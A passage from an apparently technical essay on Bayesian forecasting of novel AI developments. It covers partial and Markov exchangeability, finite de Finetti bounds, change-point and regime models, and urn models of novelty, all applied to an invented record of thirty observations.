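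Suppose the black ball has weight 10 in every urn. The later group in the invented record has ten observations, so its next draw is black with probability 10/20. Each kind's first appearance in a group comes from the oracle urn, so that urn has supplied a colour at least 11 times, four for the earlier group and seven for the later one. The next draw from the oracle urn then brings a new colour with probability at most 10/21. Multiplying the two probabilities gives a novelty probability of at most 0.238, a bound that lies between the pooled estimate and the later group's estimate.

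Another observation in the earlier group would be new with probability at most 10/30 × 10/21, or 0.159. The groups' figures differ in this version only because the groups have different numbers of observations. To reflect the greater variety of the later group, a forecaster would have to let the weight of the black ball differ between groups, and ten observations are very few for estimating that weight.

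Franzolini, Lijoi and colleagues (2025), in *Multivariate Species Sampling Models*, study a broad class of such models. They prove that one group teaches about another only through kinds that the groups share. Call two observations of the same kind a tie. The correlation between the probabilities that two groups give to any set of kinds is

$$\frac{P(\text{tie between the groups})}{\sqrt{P(\text{tie within one group})\times P(\text{tie within the other})}}.$$

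Under mild conditions, a correlation of 1 means that the two groups form one exchangeable sequence. In almost all models statisticians use, a correlation of 0 means that the groups are independent.

These are probabilities under the prior, but the same ratio roughly measures how similar the two groups are in the invented record. Ties make up 7 of the 200 pairs with one observation from each group, 45 of the 190 pairs within the earlier group, and 4 of the 45 pairs within the later one, so the ratio is about a quarter. All seven ties between the groups involve the single late appearance of A, and without it the ratio would be zero.

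The choice of model can matter more than the data. In the nested Dirichlet process, one of the models in this class, two groups either have identical frequencies or share no kinds, so a single shared kind proves that the frequencies are identical. A forecaster who applied this model to the invented record would have to pool all 30 observations because of one A, however different the groups looked otherwise. The oracle urn avoids this problem because its groups can share some kinds and still have different frequencies.

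In *Bayesian inference on beta diversity via feature allocation models*, Stolf, Rigon and Dunson (2026) model surveys in which one sample can contain several species, much as several kinds of AI development can occur in one month. They derive separate formulas for the number of species recorded at one site, across all sites combined, and shared by two sites. They apply the model to data on more than 15,000 species of airborne fungi recorded at over 30 sites.

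In their model, λ is the expected total number of species. If a species has probability a of being recorded at one site and b at another, the sites are expected to share λab species. The expected numbers at the two sites are λa and λb, so multiplying them and dividing by the expected number shared gives λ. The invented record has four kinds in the earlier group and seven in the later one, with one kind in both, so a rough estimate of the total is 4 × 7/1, or 28. Ten have appeared, which leaves about 18 unseen.

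That figure is very fragile because it, too, depends entirely on A. It also assumes that whether a kind appears in one period is unrelated to whether it appears in the other. Two forests may share few species because surveyors have missed most of what lives there, but two periods of AI research may share few kinds because people have abandoned the old methods. In that case, the small overlap is not evidence of a large unseen stock.

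A kind can also be missing because nobody reported it. Stolf and colleagues treat the chance of recording a species as the chance that it is present multiplied by the chance that a surveyor detects it when present. The data determine only this product, so the researchers recalculate their results under several assumed detection rates. A compiler of AI developments who relies on news reports would need to do the same, because news reports tend to leave out repeats.

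### Grouping by the previous observation

In 1959 de Finetti suggested a different way to group observations, by what came immediately before them. In a sequence of 0s and 1s, the observations that follow a 0 form one group and those that follow a 1 form another. This suits a process in which each state tends to repeat or to lead to a particular successor, such as the sticky Markov chain that makes the Good–Turing estimate inaccurate.

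Diaconis and Freedman used a closely related condition, now usually called Markov exchangeability. Two sequences must have the same probability if they start in the same state and contain each transition the same number of times. The sequences 0010 and 0100 both start with 0 and contain one transition from 0 to 0, one from 0 to 1 and one from 1 to 0, so they must be equally probable. The sequence 0001 has the same number of 0s and 1s as these but different transitions, so its probability can differ.

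A process is recurrent if, with probability 1, it returns to its first state infinitely many times. Diaconis and Freedman (1980), in *De Finetti's Theorem for Markov Chains*, proved that a recurrent process is Markov exchangeable if and only if it is a mixture of Markov chains. For a process that starts in state x₀, this means that

$$P(X_1=x_1,\dots,X_n=x_n)=\int Q(x_0,x_1)\,Q(x_1,x_2)\cdots Q(x_{n-1},x_n)\,d\mu(Q),$$

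where Q(i, j) is the probability of moving from state i to state j, and μ spreads belief over the possible tables of these probabilities. The process behaves as if someone had picked one table at random at the start and followed it forever. A forecaster can therefore learn the table from past transitions, just as she learns fixed frequencies from counts under ordinary exchangeability.

Fortini, Ladelli and colleagues (2002), in *On mixtures of distributions of Markov chains*, connect this theorem to de Finetti's groups. For each state, they list the state that followed its first visit, second visit and so on. They prove that the order within every list is uninformative exactly when the process is recurrent and Markov exchangeable.

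A short record of many kinds provides little data for estimating such a model. The 30 observations of the invented record contain 29 transitions between kinds. Of the 23 distinct transitions, 17 occur only once. The record ends with the only J, so it contains no information about what follows a J. Here, too, the forecaster can use an oracle urn, shared by the urns of the different kinds. Fortini and Petrone describe this construction, which creates a new urn whenever a new kind appears and yields a process that is both Markov exchangeable and recurrent.

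J's own urn contains only its black ball, so the thirty-first observation must come from the oracle urn. The oracle urn has supplied a colour at least 24 times, once for the opening A and once for each of the 23 different transitions. If every black ball has a weight of 10, the probability that the thirty-first observation is new is therefore at most 10/34, or 0.29. If that observation were an A, the probability that the next would be new would be at most 10/18 × 10/35, or 0.16, because the record already contains eight successors of A. A Markov exchangeable process can therefore produce new kinds, but in this model the old kinds keep recurring.

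### Five zeros and then ones forever

Paradigm shifts are often irreversible. Let 0 stand for a month without reasoning models and 1 for a month with them. The sequence switched from 0 to 1 in September 2024, and hardly anyone expects it to switch back. A process that never switches back isn't recurrent, so Diaconis and Freedman's theorem doesn't apply.

To see what can go wrong, take a process that always produces 0 five times and 1 forever after:

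$$0,0,0,0,0,1,1,1,1,\dots$$

It is Markov exchangeable. After ten observations, for example, it has made four transitions from 0 to 0, one from 0 to 1, four from 1 to 1 and none from 1 to 0. The only sequence that starts at 0 and has these counts is five 0s followed by five 1s, so the condition holds trivially.

But no mixture of Markov chains on these two states can produce it. In a Markov chain that stays in 0 with probability s, the run of 0s has length k with probability sᵏ⁻¹(1 − s), which is a geometric waiting time. A mixture averages this over different values of s:

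$$P(\text{the run has length }k)=\int s^{k-1}(1-s)\,d\mu(s).$$

For k = 5, the integrand has a maximum of 0.082, at s = 0.8. So no mixture can give a run of exactly five 0s a probability above 8.2%, whereas this process gives it probability 1.

The five 0s have the successor list 0, 0, 0, 0, 1. The 1 must come last because the process never returns to 0 after leaving it, whereas in an exchangeable list the 1 would be equally likely to come first. Fortini and colleagues use a three-state example with the same feature to show that, without recurrence, Markov exchangeability is weaker than exchangeability within the successor lists.

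One could restore the Markov property by adding states, for instance by numbering the 0s from first to fifth. But each numbered state would occur only once, so the forecaster would have no repeated transitions to learn from.

The difficulty goes beyond this one process. Di Cecco (2009), in *On the extendibility of partially and Markov exchangeable binary sequences*, credits Diaconis and Freedman with the result that every infinite Markov-exchangeable sequence of 0s and 1s that starts with 0 is a mixture of recurrent Markov chains and sequences that switch permanently from 0 to 1 after a fixed number of 0s. The length of the run of 0s before a permanent switch can have any probability distribution, so Markov exchangeability does not help a forecaster predict when the switch will come.

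A mixture of Markov chains does restrict the timing, but in a way that many forecasters would reject. The longer the run of 0s, the more weight shifts to chains that seldom leave 0, so the chance of a switch at the next step can only fall or stay the same. If all values of s are equally likely beforehand, that chance is 1/2 after one 0, 1/3 after two and 1/6 after five. Someone who thinks a shift is becoming more likely, perhaps because the necessary compute is getting cheaper, can't express this belief with such a mixture.

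A stationary process with countably many states returns to its first state infinitely often with probability 1, so a forecaster who expects a permanent change cannot assume stationarity either.

### Trusting the symmetry for a few dozen observations

De Finetti's theorem and its Markov version apply to sequences that can be extended indefinitely. A forecaster may treat 30 past developments and the next ten as exchangeable without assuming the same of the next ten thousand.

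De Finetti's formula can fail for a finite sequence. If one red and one black card are shuffled and both are dealt, the two orders are equally probable, so the sequence is exchangeable, but the cards always differ. Two independent draws with probability p of red differ with probability 2p(1 − p), which is at most 1/2, so no mixture of independent draws can match the deal. A finite exchangeable sequence can be described exactly as cards dealt without replacement from a shuffled deck of unknown composition.

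The formula becomes approximately correct for a short stretch of a much longer exchangeable sequence. Diaconis and Freedman give the bounds in *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* (1980). Let n be the length of the whole sequence and k the length of the stretch. The total variation distance between the stretch and the nearest mixture of independent draws is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two give to any event. It is at most

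$$\frac{ck}{n}\ \text{ if there are } c \text{ possible kinds},\qquad \frac{k(k-1)}{2n}\ \text{ for any number of kinds}.$$

Both bounds are twice as large in the 1980 paper, because it uses a distance equal to twice the largest difference in probability. We can check the constant with the two cards. With k = n = 2, the second bound is 1/2, which is exactly the smallest possible distance in that example. *Finite de Finetti bounds in relative entropy* (Gavalakis, Johnson and Kontoyiannis, 2024) also uses the doubled distance but gives k(k − 1)/(2n), half the correct value. Its inequality for sampling with and without replacement has the correct k(k − 1)/n.

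The table shows how long a stretch the second bound guarantees to be within 0.05 of a mixture.

| Observations treated as exchangeable (n) | Longest stretch with a guaranteed distance of at most 0.05 (k) |
|---|---|
| 40 | 2 |
| 100 | 3 |
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 32 |

The forecaster would have to assume the symmetry holds for 9,300 observations to cover the 30 in the invented record and the next one. With n = 40 and k = 31, the bound is 11.6, which is useless because the distance cannot exceed 1. A fixed list of ten kinds would reduce the requirement to 6,200 observations, but it would also rule out any kind not on the list.

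These are worst-case figures, and *Finite Exchangeable Sequences* gives examples showing that the rates can't be improved. One realistic bad case is a list of 100 open problems, each solvable only once, with every order of solution equally likely. Ten independent draws from the list would include a repeat with probability 37%, but the first ten solutions never include one. The bound for this case is 0.45.

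The Good–Turing argument doesn't need long-run frequencies. The estimate for the pooled record requires 31 observations to be exchangeable, and the estimate for the later group requires 11 to be exchangeable given the other 20. A forecaster who trusts the symmetry for only a few dozen observations can therefore use both estimates. She may also use the De Morgan–Ewens rule or Pitman's rule, but each comes from a model of an infinite sequence, so choosing one is a further assumption that her limited judgement of symmetry doesn't justify.

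Short sequences cause similar trouble for Markov exchangeability. Di Cecco finds that, among Markov-exchangeable distributions for five binary observations starting with 0, only 11% by volume can be extended to ten observations while remaining Markov exchangeable. Judging ten observations to be Markov exchangeable is therefore a much stronger assumption than judging five to be, although volume doesn't measure plausibility. Zaman (1986), in *A Finite Form of De Finetti's Theorem for Stationary Markov Exchangeability*, proves that a short stretch of a long, stationary Markov-exchangeable sequence is nearly a mixture of Markov chains. Because it requires stationarity, the result doesn't suit a field that someone expects to change permanently.

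### Which conditions an AI record could meet

Grouping by field or laboratory reasonably describes differences that exist at one time. New kinds may well appear at different rates in mathematics and robotics, and a joint prior lets the forecaster learn about one from the other. But each field's frequencies must still stay constant over time. If AI progress speeds up everywhere at once, or a new training method changes what researchers in every field can do, order will matter within every group. Dividing the groups by period as well would help, but a record of 30 observations would soon have only a handful in each group.

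Markov exchangeability with recurrence could suit a sequence whose states come back, such as which company has the best benchmark score each month. A company can lose the lead and regain it several times within a few years. Kinds of development are less suitable, because some replace others permanently. For those, the condition either fails or, as with the one-way switch, holds but gives the forecaster nothing to learn from.

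Grouping by period seems the most natural choice when outside evidence dates a break. Within a year or two of similar research, it may be reasonable to treat the order of developments as uninformative. Knowing which group the next observation will belong to is much harder. Franzolini and colleagues test their models on a problem in which a sampler chooses among several sites to discover as many species as possible. A forecaster can't go back to 2023 for another observation the way an ecologist can return to a familiar forest, and the next observation may belong to a period that has only just begun.

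The theorems cover observations whose groups are already known, so they can't give the probability r that the next observation will belong to the present group. In the invented record, the estimated novelty probability is 0.4 if the later group continues, but it could be anything from 0 to 1 if a new period begins. The overall novelty probability therefore lies between 0.4r and 0.4r + (1 − r). This range is 0.36 to 0.46 for r = 0.9 and 0.2 to 0.7 for r = 0.5.

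Even when r is high, the group may well end during a longer forecast. If it has a 90% chance of surviving each observation, it has only a 35% chance of surviving the next ten. A forecaster who wants to use 0.4 for all ten needs evidence about what is driving the current period, such as whether companies can keep scaling up the training methods behind it.

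## Modelling regimes with change points

When no outside evidence dates a break, a forecaster can try to infer its date from the record itself. Change-point models do this by treating the observations within a regime as exchangeable and letting their probabilities change abruptly at each change point. *A note on the Dirichlet process prior in Bayesian nonparametric inference* (Petrone and Raftery, 1997) describes this as partial exchangeability with unknown groups. *On a Nonparametric Change Point Detection Model in Markovian Regimes* (Martínez and Mena, 2014) traces the full Bayesian treatment to a 1975 paper by A. F. M. Smith, who allowed for one change point and assumed that the regimes on either side of it were independent.

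### Averaging over every way to cut the record

A record of 30 observations has 29 gaps, and a regime could end at any of them, so there are 2²⁹, or about 537 million, ways to divide the record into regimes. Barry and Hartigan (1992), in *Product Partition Models for Change Point Problems*, found a convenient way to weigh them all. Give every possible regime, meaning every unbroken stretch R of the record, a prior weight c(R), and make the prior probability of a division proportional to the product of its regimes' weights. If observations in different regimes are independent once the division is known, the posterior probability is also a product:

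$$P(\text{division}\mid\text{data})\propto\prod_{R}c(R)\,m(R).$$

Here m(R) is the probability of the observations in R, averaged over the prior for that regime's parameters. To predict the next observation, the forecaster averages the predictions from all the divisions, weighting each by its division's posterior probability.

The weights reflect how many regimes the forecaster expects. Martínez and Mena base theirs on Pitman's rule, treating regimes as kinds. With θ = 1 and σ = 0, the expected number of regimes under their prior is about four in 30 observations. A simpler choice gives each gap the same probability of containing a change. Erdman and Emerson (2007) use this version in *bcp* and apply it to 103 quarterly values of the US real interest rate from 1961 to 1986. It detects changes in 1972, 1979 and 1981, and gives a smaller but noticeable probability to one in late 1982, where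 one non-Bayesian method detects a break and another doesn't. The forecaster can include that uncertainty in her forecast without deciding whether the 1982 change occurred.

### The invented record as new and old outcomes

To apply this to the invented record, we label each observation new or old, depending on whether its kind had appeared before. Four of the first 20 observations are new, and so are six of the last 10. Suppose each regime has a constant novelty rate and the forecaster considers every rate between 0 and 1 equally likely beforehand. For a regime of n observations, s of them new, this gives

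$$m=\frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{s}}.$$

*Inference of Dynamic Regimes in the Microbiome* (2017) uses the same kind of model for the presence or absence of microbial species over time.

| Model | Probability of the new/old sequence | Chance that observation 31 is new |
|---|---|---|
| One constant rate | 1 in 931 million | 11/32 ≈ 0.344 |
| A break after observation 20 | 1 in 235 million | 7/12 ≈ 0.583 |

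The sequence is about 4 times as probable under the model with a break as under the model with a single rate. This ratio is the Bayes factor. If the forecaster considered the two models equally likely beforehand, she now gives the break model a probability of 80%, and the weighted average of their forecasts is 0.535.

The Bayes factor of 4 applies only to someone who already had a reason to suspect a break after observation 20. When the date is unknown, *Bagel* (Yang, Fearnhead and Grose, 2026) averages the Bayes factor over the possible positions. With equal weight on all 29 gaps, the average for the invented record is 1.1, which is almost no evidence of a change. At 17 of the 29 positions, a break fits worse than a single rate. With even prior odds, the forecast falls from 0.535 to 0.415 when the date is unknown, so having a date from outside the record, such as September 2024, makes a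 large difference.

The new/old labels discard information about which kinds recur. Giving each regime its own De Morgan–Ewens urn would keep that information, but independent urns never produce the same colour. The late recurrence of A would therefore rule out a break after observation 20, much as it did in the nested Dirichlet process.

If no kind crosses the boundary, separate urns can cause the opposite error. Petrone and Raftery simulated 20 measurements with no change point, and an ordinary model gave a Bayes factor of 7.3 against a change. They then gave each regime a Dirichlet process prior, which generates repeats in the same way as the De Morgan–Ewens urn, and the Bayes factor became about 5,000 in favour of a change. The 20 measurements were all different, and under this prior a lack of repeats is more probable in two short regimes than in one long one.

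A list of AI milestones would have the same effect. One urn with θ = 1 gives ten different kinds in a row a probability of 1/10!. Two urns, each supplying five of the ten, give (1/5!)², which is 252 times as large. This model would therefore give strong evidence of a break in the middle of the list, even though the list contains no information about whether anything changed. An oracle urn would let the regimes share kinds, but the forecaster would have to choose more parameters.

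### Why the permutation test looked stronger

The permutation test gave a probability of about 1.5 in a million for so extreme an order, which sounds like far stronger evidence than a Bayes factor of 4. The results differ mainly because the two calculations have different null hypotheses. If the novelty rate is constant, the ten new observations are equally likely to fall anywhere in the record, so on average 3.3 land in the last ten places, and six or more land there 3.9% of the time. In an exchangeable species model, new kinds cluster near the start because common kinds nearly always first appear early. Randomly reordering the invented record puts only 1.5 first appearances in the last ten places on average, so six is much more surprising.

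A constant novelty rate is not a species model. Zito, Rigon and colleagues (2020), in *Bayesian nonparametric modelling of sequential discoveries*, point out that the first observation is always new, and they require the probability of a discovery to fall after that. They also note that De Morgan–Ewens is the only species-sampling model in which the new/old outcomes are independent, which makes it easy to use as an alternative null hypothesis. With the first observation left out, since it is new under any species model, the two-rate model makes the rest of the sequence 6.7 times as probable as one constant rate does, and 35 times as probable as De Morgan–Ewens does with θ = 5.

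A factor of 35 is still modest, partly because the two-rate model doesn't describe the record well either. All four new kinds in the first 20 observations arrived within the first eight, which would have had a probability of only 1.4% if the rate had been constant over those 20. A poorly fitting alternative model weakens a Bayes factor but doesn't affect a permutation test. The forecaster could replace each constant rate with a falling curve like those of Zito and colleagues, though she would have to estimate more parameters from the same 30 observations.

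### Updating after each observation

*Bayesian Online Changepoint Detection* (Adams and MacKay, 2007) describes a method for data that keep arriving. It tracks the run length r, the number of observations since the last change. The forecaster also needs a hazard rate H, the probability that the current regime ends at the next step, given how long it has lasted. The hazard can vary with the regime's age. If it is the same at every age, regimes last 1/H observations on average.

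At any time, the forecaster has a probability for each possible run length. When observation xₜ arrives, she updates them in four steps:

1. For each run length r, calculate πᵣ(xₜ), the probability that a regime containing the last r observations would give to xₜ.
2. Multiply the probability of r by πᵣ(xₜ)(1 − H) and assign the result to run length r + 1. This covers the case in which the regime continues.
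3. Multiply the probability of r by πᵣ(xₜ)H, add the results for all r, and assign the total to run length 0. This covers the case in which the next observation starts a new regime.
4. Divide all these numbers by their sum, so that they add up to 1.

Her forecast is the average over run lengths:

$$P(x_{t+1}\mid x_1,\dots,x_t)=\sum_r \pi_r(x_{t+1})\,P(r_t=r\mid x_1,\dots,x_t).$$

For r = 0 there are no observations to learn from, so π₀ comes entirely from the prior for a new regime.

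Suppose the forecaster is sure that the first 20 observations of the invented record form one regime, and she uses a hazard of 10% from then on. Observation 21 is new. The old regime gave this a probability of 5/22, or 0.227, while a fresh regime with an unknown rate gave it 1/2. Her probability that a new regime began at observation 21 therefore rises from 10% to

$$\frac{0.1\times0.5}{0.1\times0.5+0.9\times0.227}\approx 20\%.$$

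Observation 22 is another E, which counts as old, so the probability that the current regime began at observation 21 drops to 9%. After observation 30, her probability of at least one change since observation 20 is 76%, but most of that comes from the 10% hazard she chose, which by itself implies a 65% chance of a change in those ten steps. No single observation after observation 20 has more than a 12% probability of being the start of the current regime. Her forecast for observation 31 is 0.52.

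With a constant hazard H, the probability of run length 0 can't signal a change. It equals H whatever the data, because the first observation of the new regime hasn't arrived yet. *Stream Assembly Is an Uncontrolled Treatment in Streaming Intrusion-Detection Benchmarks* (2026) demonstrates this with a hazard of 0.001, where a jump of six standard deviations in the data left the probability at exactly 0.001. The total probability of several short run lengths is a better measure to monitor for changes.

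Adams and MacKay chose the hazard in advance in all three of their applications. For a record of coal-mining disasters from 1851 to 1962, they set it to one change per 1,000 weeks. A short AI record contains little information about the right value. Suppose one forecaster initially expects a change every 100 observations, with a prior that carries as much weight as 100 observations. Another expects a change every five, with a prior that carries as much weight as ten. After learning that the invented record had exactly one change in its 29 gaps, the first forecaster puts the chance of another change within the next ten observations at 14%, and the second puts it at 51%.

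Recent research has made these methods faster and improved how they report uncertainty. Yang and colleagues keep the computation per update constant by merging neighbouring change dates that have similar implications. They also suggest placing the prior on how long ago the change happened, since someone still monitoring a stream would probably have noticed an old change. The method in *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (2025) produces narrower credible sets (sets of dates that contain the change with a stated probability) than existing alternatives, and these still contain the true date as often as they should. With 30 observations, however, computing time is no obstacle, and a better algorithm can't make up for the lack of data.

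### Forecasting past the next break

The estimate of 0.535 assumes that the next observation belongs to the latest regime in the record. As with known groups, a 10% chance that it begins a new one, with an unknown novelty rate, turns the forecast into an interval:

$$0.9\times0.535\approx0.48\quad\text{to}\quad 0.9\times0.535+0.1\approx0.58.$$

A uniform prior for the new rate would give a single figure of 0.53, but nothing in the record supports that prior. The interval also widens quickly. If the hazard stays at 10%, the interval for observation 40 runs from 0.19 to 0.84.

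Economists have the same difficulty forecasting interest rates and inflation. *A Comparison of Forecasting Procedures For Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) explains that if regimes are unrelated, the forecast immediately after a break depends entirely on the prior.

In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (working paper 2004, final version 2006), Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann assume that the parameters of every regime come from one common distribution. They estimate this distribution from past regimes and use it to predict the parameters of a new one. They also estimate how likely a break is at each future date, then average their forecasts over the possibilities of no break, one break and several.

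They tried this on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills, using monthly data from 1947 to 1997 to forecast the following five years. The data best supported a model with six past breaks. Their forecasts had a typical error (root mean squared error) of 1.36 percentage points, against 2.06 for a model fitted to the whole history and 2.00 for one fitted to only the latest five years. Most of the gain came after 2000, when rates fell sharply and a model that allowed no new breaks kept forecasting rates that were too high.

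One interest rate over one five-year period is a limited test. Bauwens and colleagues compared this method with several others on 23 US economic series. For forecasts one quarter ahead, some model that allowed for breaks was the most accurate on 83% of the series, but the advantage was usually below 5%, and no method was consistently best. These results support allowing for breaks but give little guidance on how to model them in a field with far less data.

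### Treating regimes as exchangeable

Pesaran and colleagues in effect treat regimes as exchangeable. In de Finetti's terms, past regimes and the next one are all draws from the same unknown distribution. Observations on either side of a break needn't be exchangeable, but the forecaster still has a formal basis for learning about the next regime from past ones.

If a forecaster treats the novelty rates of different regimes as exchangeable, she doesn't have to discard everything before the latest break, and she can draw some conclusions without choosing a prior. For example, if three regimes have exchangeable novelty rates that are never equal, the third has a one-in-three chance of having the highest rate, as judged before any of them begins.

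With only a handful of regimes, most answers come from the prior. Suppose a forecaster has seen two regimes of different kinds and wants the probability that the next will be of a third kind. The De Morgan–Ewens rule gives θ/(θ + 2), which is 5% for θ = 0.1, 33% for θ = 1 and 83% for θ = 10. Two regimes are too few for her to estimate θ. Pesaran and colleagues had seven regimes and about 600 monthly observations, and most of their priors made little difference. But one prior governed how much regimes could differ, and setting it too low forced the regimes to look alike.

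She must also decide what to treat as exchangeable. In the invented record, 20% of observations in the earlier regime are new and 60% in the later one. If novelty rates are exchangeable across regimes, a natural guess for the next regime is near the average, 40%. *Estimation and Forecasting in Models with Multiple Breaks* (Koop and Potter, 2007) develops a rival approach, which Bauwens and colleagues describe as centring each new regime on the one before. That suggests 60%. The odds of novelty rose sixfold at the first break, so if the changes between regimes are exchangeable instead, another sixfold rise would take the rate to 90%.

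The same choice arises in forecasts of economic growth. In *Long-term growth as a sequence of exponential modes*, Hanson (1998) divides two million years of world output into hunting, farming and industry, each of which grew about a hundred times as fast as its predecessor. He concludes that this "weakly suggests" that a new mode could appear within a century, with output doubling in days. His forecast assumes that a new transition would probably resemble the old ones, as shown by a passage quoted in Cold Takes' *A note on historical economic growth*. It therefore treats the ratios between successive growth rates as exchangeable, with only two past transitions as evidence. If the growth rates themselves were exchangeable, three modes would have a one-in-six chance of appearing in ascending order, and we would have no reason to expect another hundredfold jump.

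A deeper objection is that each regime may alter how the next one arises. Under exchangeability, the sequence industry, farming, hunting would be as probable as the one that occurred, but industry depended on the food surpluses and towns that farming had made possible. Coefficient Giving's *Could advanced AI drive explosive economic growth* discusses a general mechanism of this kind, in which growth can accelerate when output pays for more of the inputs that produce it, provided these inputs have increasing returns. In this account, each regime starts where the last one ended, so the regimes are not separate draws from a fixed distribution.

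AI research may be an especially clear case of one regime affecting the next. If METR's guess that AI causes most of the current acceleration at Anthropic is right, the present regime is already influencing when the next one begins and how fast it will be. The hazard rate and the distribution of new regimes would then both depend on what has happened so far. A model with exchangeable regimes and a constant hazard can adjust its estimates after novelty rises. But before any data arrive, it gives every regime the same expected novelty rate, so it can't represent the belief that each regime will have a higher rate than the last.

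One fix is to make the transitions depend on measured causes. Pesaran and colleagues suggest this for economic data, using factors such as the likelihood of an oil shock. A forecaster of AI could use compute or the share of research that AI performs. She would then need to assume only that regimes are exchangeable after accounting for those causes. But she would have to estimate each cause's effect from two or three regimes, and almost anything that has risen over the past decade would appear to explain them.

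## When discoveries make further discoveries more likely

Regime models need outside causes, such as compute, to explain why one regime replaces another. A forecaster can also model feedback directly, by letting each discovery change the chance of the next. Some kinds of feedback leave exchangeability intact, so the order of events remains uninformative.

### Feedback that leaves order uninformative

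The standard example is an urn named after the mathematician George Pólya. It starts with one red ball and one black ball. Whoever draws a ball puts it back with another of the same colour, so every draw makes its own colour more likely next time. Two reds and a black can arrive in different orders, for instance

$$P(\text{red, red, black})=\frac12\times\frac23\times\frac14=\frac1{12},\qquad P(\text{red, black, red})=\frac12\times\frac13\times\frac24=\frac1{12}.$$

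The denominators are 2, 3 and 4 in both cases because the urn gains one ball per draw. The numerators are 1 and 2 for the reds and 1 for the black, regardless of the order in which they are drawn. In general, any particular order of r reds and b blacks has probability r! b!/(r + b + 1)!, so the draws are exchangeable even though each one changes the urn.

After s reds in n draws, the next ball is red with probability (s + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. De Finetti's theorem gives a second description of the same process, as independent draws with a fixed frequency of red picked at random between 0 and 1. In the first description, drawing a red ball makes later reds more likely. In the second, it has no effect on later draws and is only evidence about the frequency. Both descriptions give every sequence the same probability, so no record of draws can show which is right. Similarly, if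 success tends to follow success in a research field, earlier discoveries may be making later ones easier, or the field may have been fertile all along.

Exchangeability fails if the number of balls added depends on the colour drawn. Suppose an urn starts with one red and one black ball, and a red ball goes back with two more reds but a black ball goes back with only one more black. The order red, red, black then has probability 1/2 × 3/4 × 1/6, or 0.0625, while red, black, red has probability 1/2 × 1/4 × 3/5, or 0.075.

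The order of observations can affect their probability even when discoveries don't make further discoveries more likely. *Dynamics on expanding spaces* (Loreto, Servedio and colleagues, 2017) reviews a model from the 1950s by the social scientist Herbert Simon. Each observation is of a new kind with constant probability p and otherwise copies a randomly chosen earlier observation. After a first A, the order A, A, B has probability (1 − p)p, and the order A, B, A has half that for any p. A failed test of exchangeability is therefore not evidence that discoveries lead to more discoveries.

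### An urn that gains new colours

The biologist Stuart Kauffman uses the term "adjacent possible" for everything one step away from what already exists. Each new thing brings others within reach. Tria, Loreto and colleagues (2013), in *The dynamics of correlated novelties*, give the example of online video sharing, which was impossible when connections ran at 14.4 kilobits per second. Their "urn with triggering" turns the idea into a model. It starts with N₀ balls, all of different colours, and each draw has up to three steps:

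1. Draw a ball at random and record its colour.
2. Put it back with ρ more balls of that colour.
3. If the colour had never come up before, also add ν + 1 balls of brand-new colours.

After n draws that have produced D colours, the next colour is new with probability

$$\frac{N_0+\nu D}{N_0+(\nu+1)D+\rho n}.$$

A repeat adds ρ balls to the urn and a new colour adds ρ + ν + 1, so the draws are not exchangeable, as with the urn with unequal reds and blacks. For example, with N₀ = 2, ρ = 2 and ν = 1, the order A, A, B has probability 3/16 and A, B, A has probability 3/20.

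*Zipf's, Heaps' and Taylor's laws* (Tria, Loreto and Servedio, 2018) restores exchangeability with a small change. When a new colour is drawn, it goes back with only ρ − (ν + 1) extra copies, so every draw adds ρ balls in total. This gives exactly Pitman's rule with θ = N₀/ρ and σ = ν/ρ. In the example, θ is 1 and σ is 0.5, the values used for the invented record from the start, and both orders have probability 1/8. A new colour still brings two unseen colours with it, so the unequal growth of the urn, not the triggering, makes order matter.

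For the invented record, the exchangeable version gives a novelty probability of 12/62, or 0.194, and the original version gives 12/82, or 0.146. Neither figure depends on when the new kinds arrived, because both formulas use only n and D. In the original version, order affects only the probability of the whole record. The invented record in its actual order is about 300 times as probable as the same observations with all ten kinds appearing first, because late novelties keep the urn small for longer. A forecaster who gives up exchangeability would therefore still have to use the order to estimate ρ and ν before she could learn from a late burst of new kinds.

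### Growth that is at most linear

How fast the number of colours grows depends on whether triggering or reinforcement is stronger:

- If ν is less than ρ, D grows in proportion to n^(ν/ρ), and the novelty probability falls towards zero.
- If ν equals ρ, D grows like n/log n, so the novelty probability still falls, but very slowly.
- If ν is greater than ρ, D approaches a straight line with slope (ν − ρ)/(ν + 1), which is also the long-run novelty probability.

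Even in the last case, the novelty probability doesn't keep rising. With ν = 10 and ρ = 1, each new colour brings eleven others, and the probability settles at 9/11, or about 0.82. The number of kinds can't grow faster than the number of observations, so strong triggering sustains a constant rate of novelty per observation. The number of new kinds per year then rises only if observations speed up.

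The probability that the next draw is new can rise temporarily. If that urn starts with a single ball and the first two draws are A, A, the third is new with probability 0.786. The probability that the fourth is new, averaged over the possible third draws, is 0.792. A forecaster using an exchangeable model can never expect such an increase. But here the probability is only recovering after the repeated A pushed it below its long-run level.

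### Evidence from words, songs and edits

Tria, Loreto and their co-authors compared the model with four large records. They estimated the exponent with which the number of kinds grew. This exponent also determines how much the chance of novelty falls as a record gets longer.

| Record | What counts as new | Exponent | Chance of novelty after a tenfold longer record, relative to before |
|---|---|---|---|
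| About 4,600 English books, 280 million words | A word | 0.45 | 28% |
| 19 million plays by 1,000 Last.fm users | An artist | 0.56 | 36% |
| The same plays | A song | 0.68 | 48% |
| Wikipedia edits up to March 2012 | A contributor's first edit of a page | 0.77 | 59% |
| 140 million tags on the bookmarking site Delicious | A tag | 0.78 | 60% |

In all of these records, novelties became rarer as observations accumulated. The researchers joined the books together in random order, so the decline in new words can't reflect a historical trend. By contrast, each Wikipedia editor they examined kept moving on to new pages at a roughly constant rate, which is the case where ν is greater than ρ.

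These growth curves are weak evidence of triggering. Tria, Loreto and Servedio argue that a growing space of possibilities is the key to how the number of kinds grows, how frequencies fall from common kinds to rare ones, and how much the number of kinds varies between histories. They conjecture that these three regularities also require such a space. That seems too strong, because they report that Pitman's rule reproduces all three whenever the number of kinds grows slower than linearly. Pitman's rule is exchangeable, so by Kingman's theorem it is equivalent to drawing from a list of unknown frequencies that was fixed at the start.

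The better evidence comes from shuffling the records. Tria and colleagues grouped songs by artist and Wikipedia pages by the page that first linked to them. For a group that appeared k times, they divided the record from the group's first appearance onwards into k equal stretches and measured how evenly the appearances were spread. Related items were much more bunched together in the real order than after shuffling. This is in effect a permutation test, and it shows that order matters in these records.

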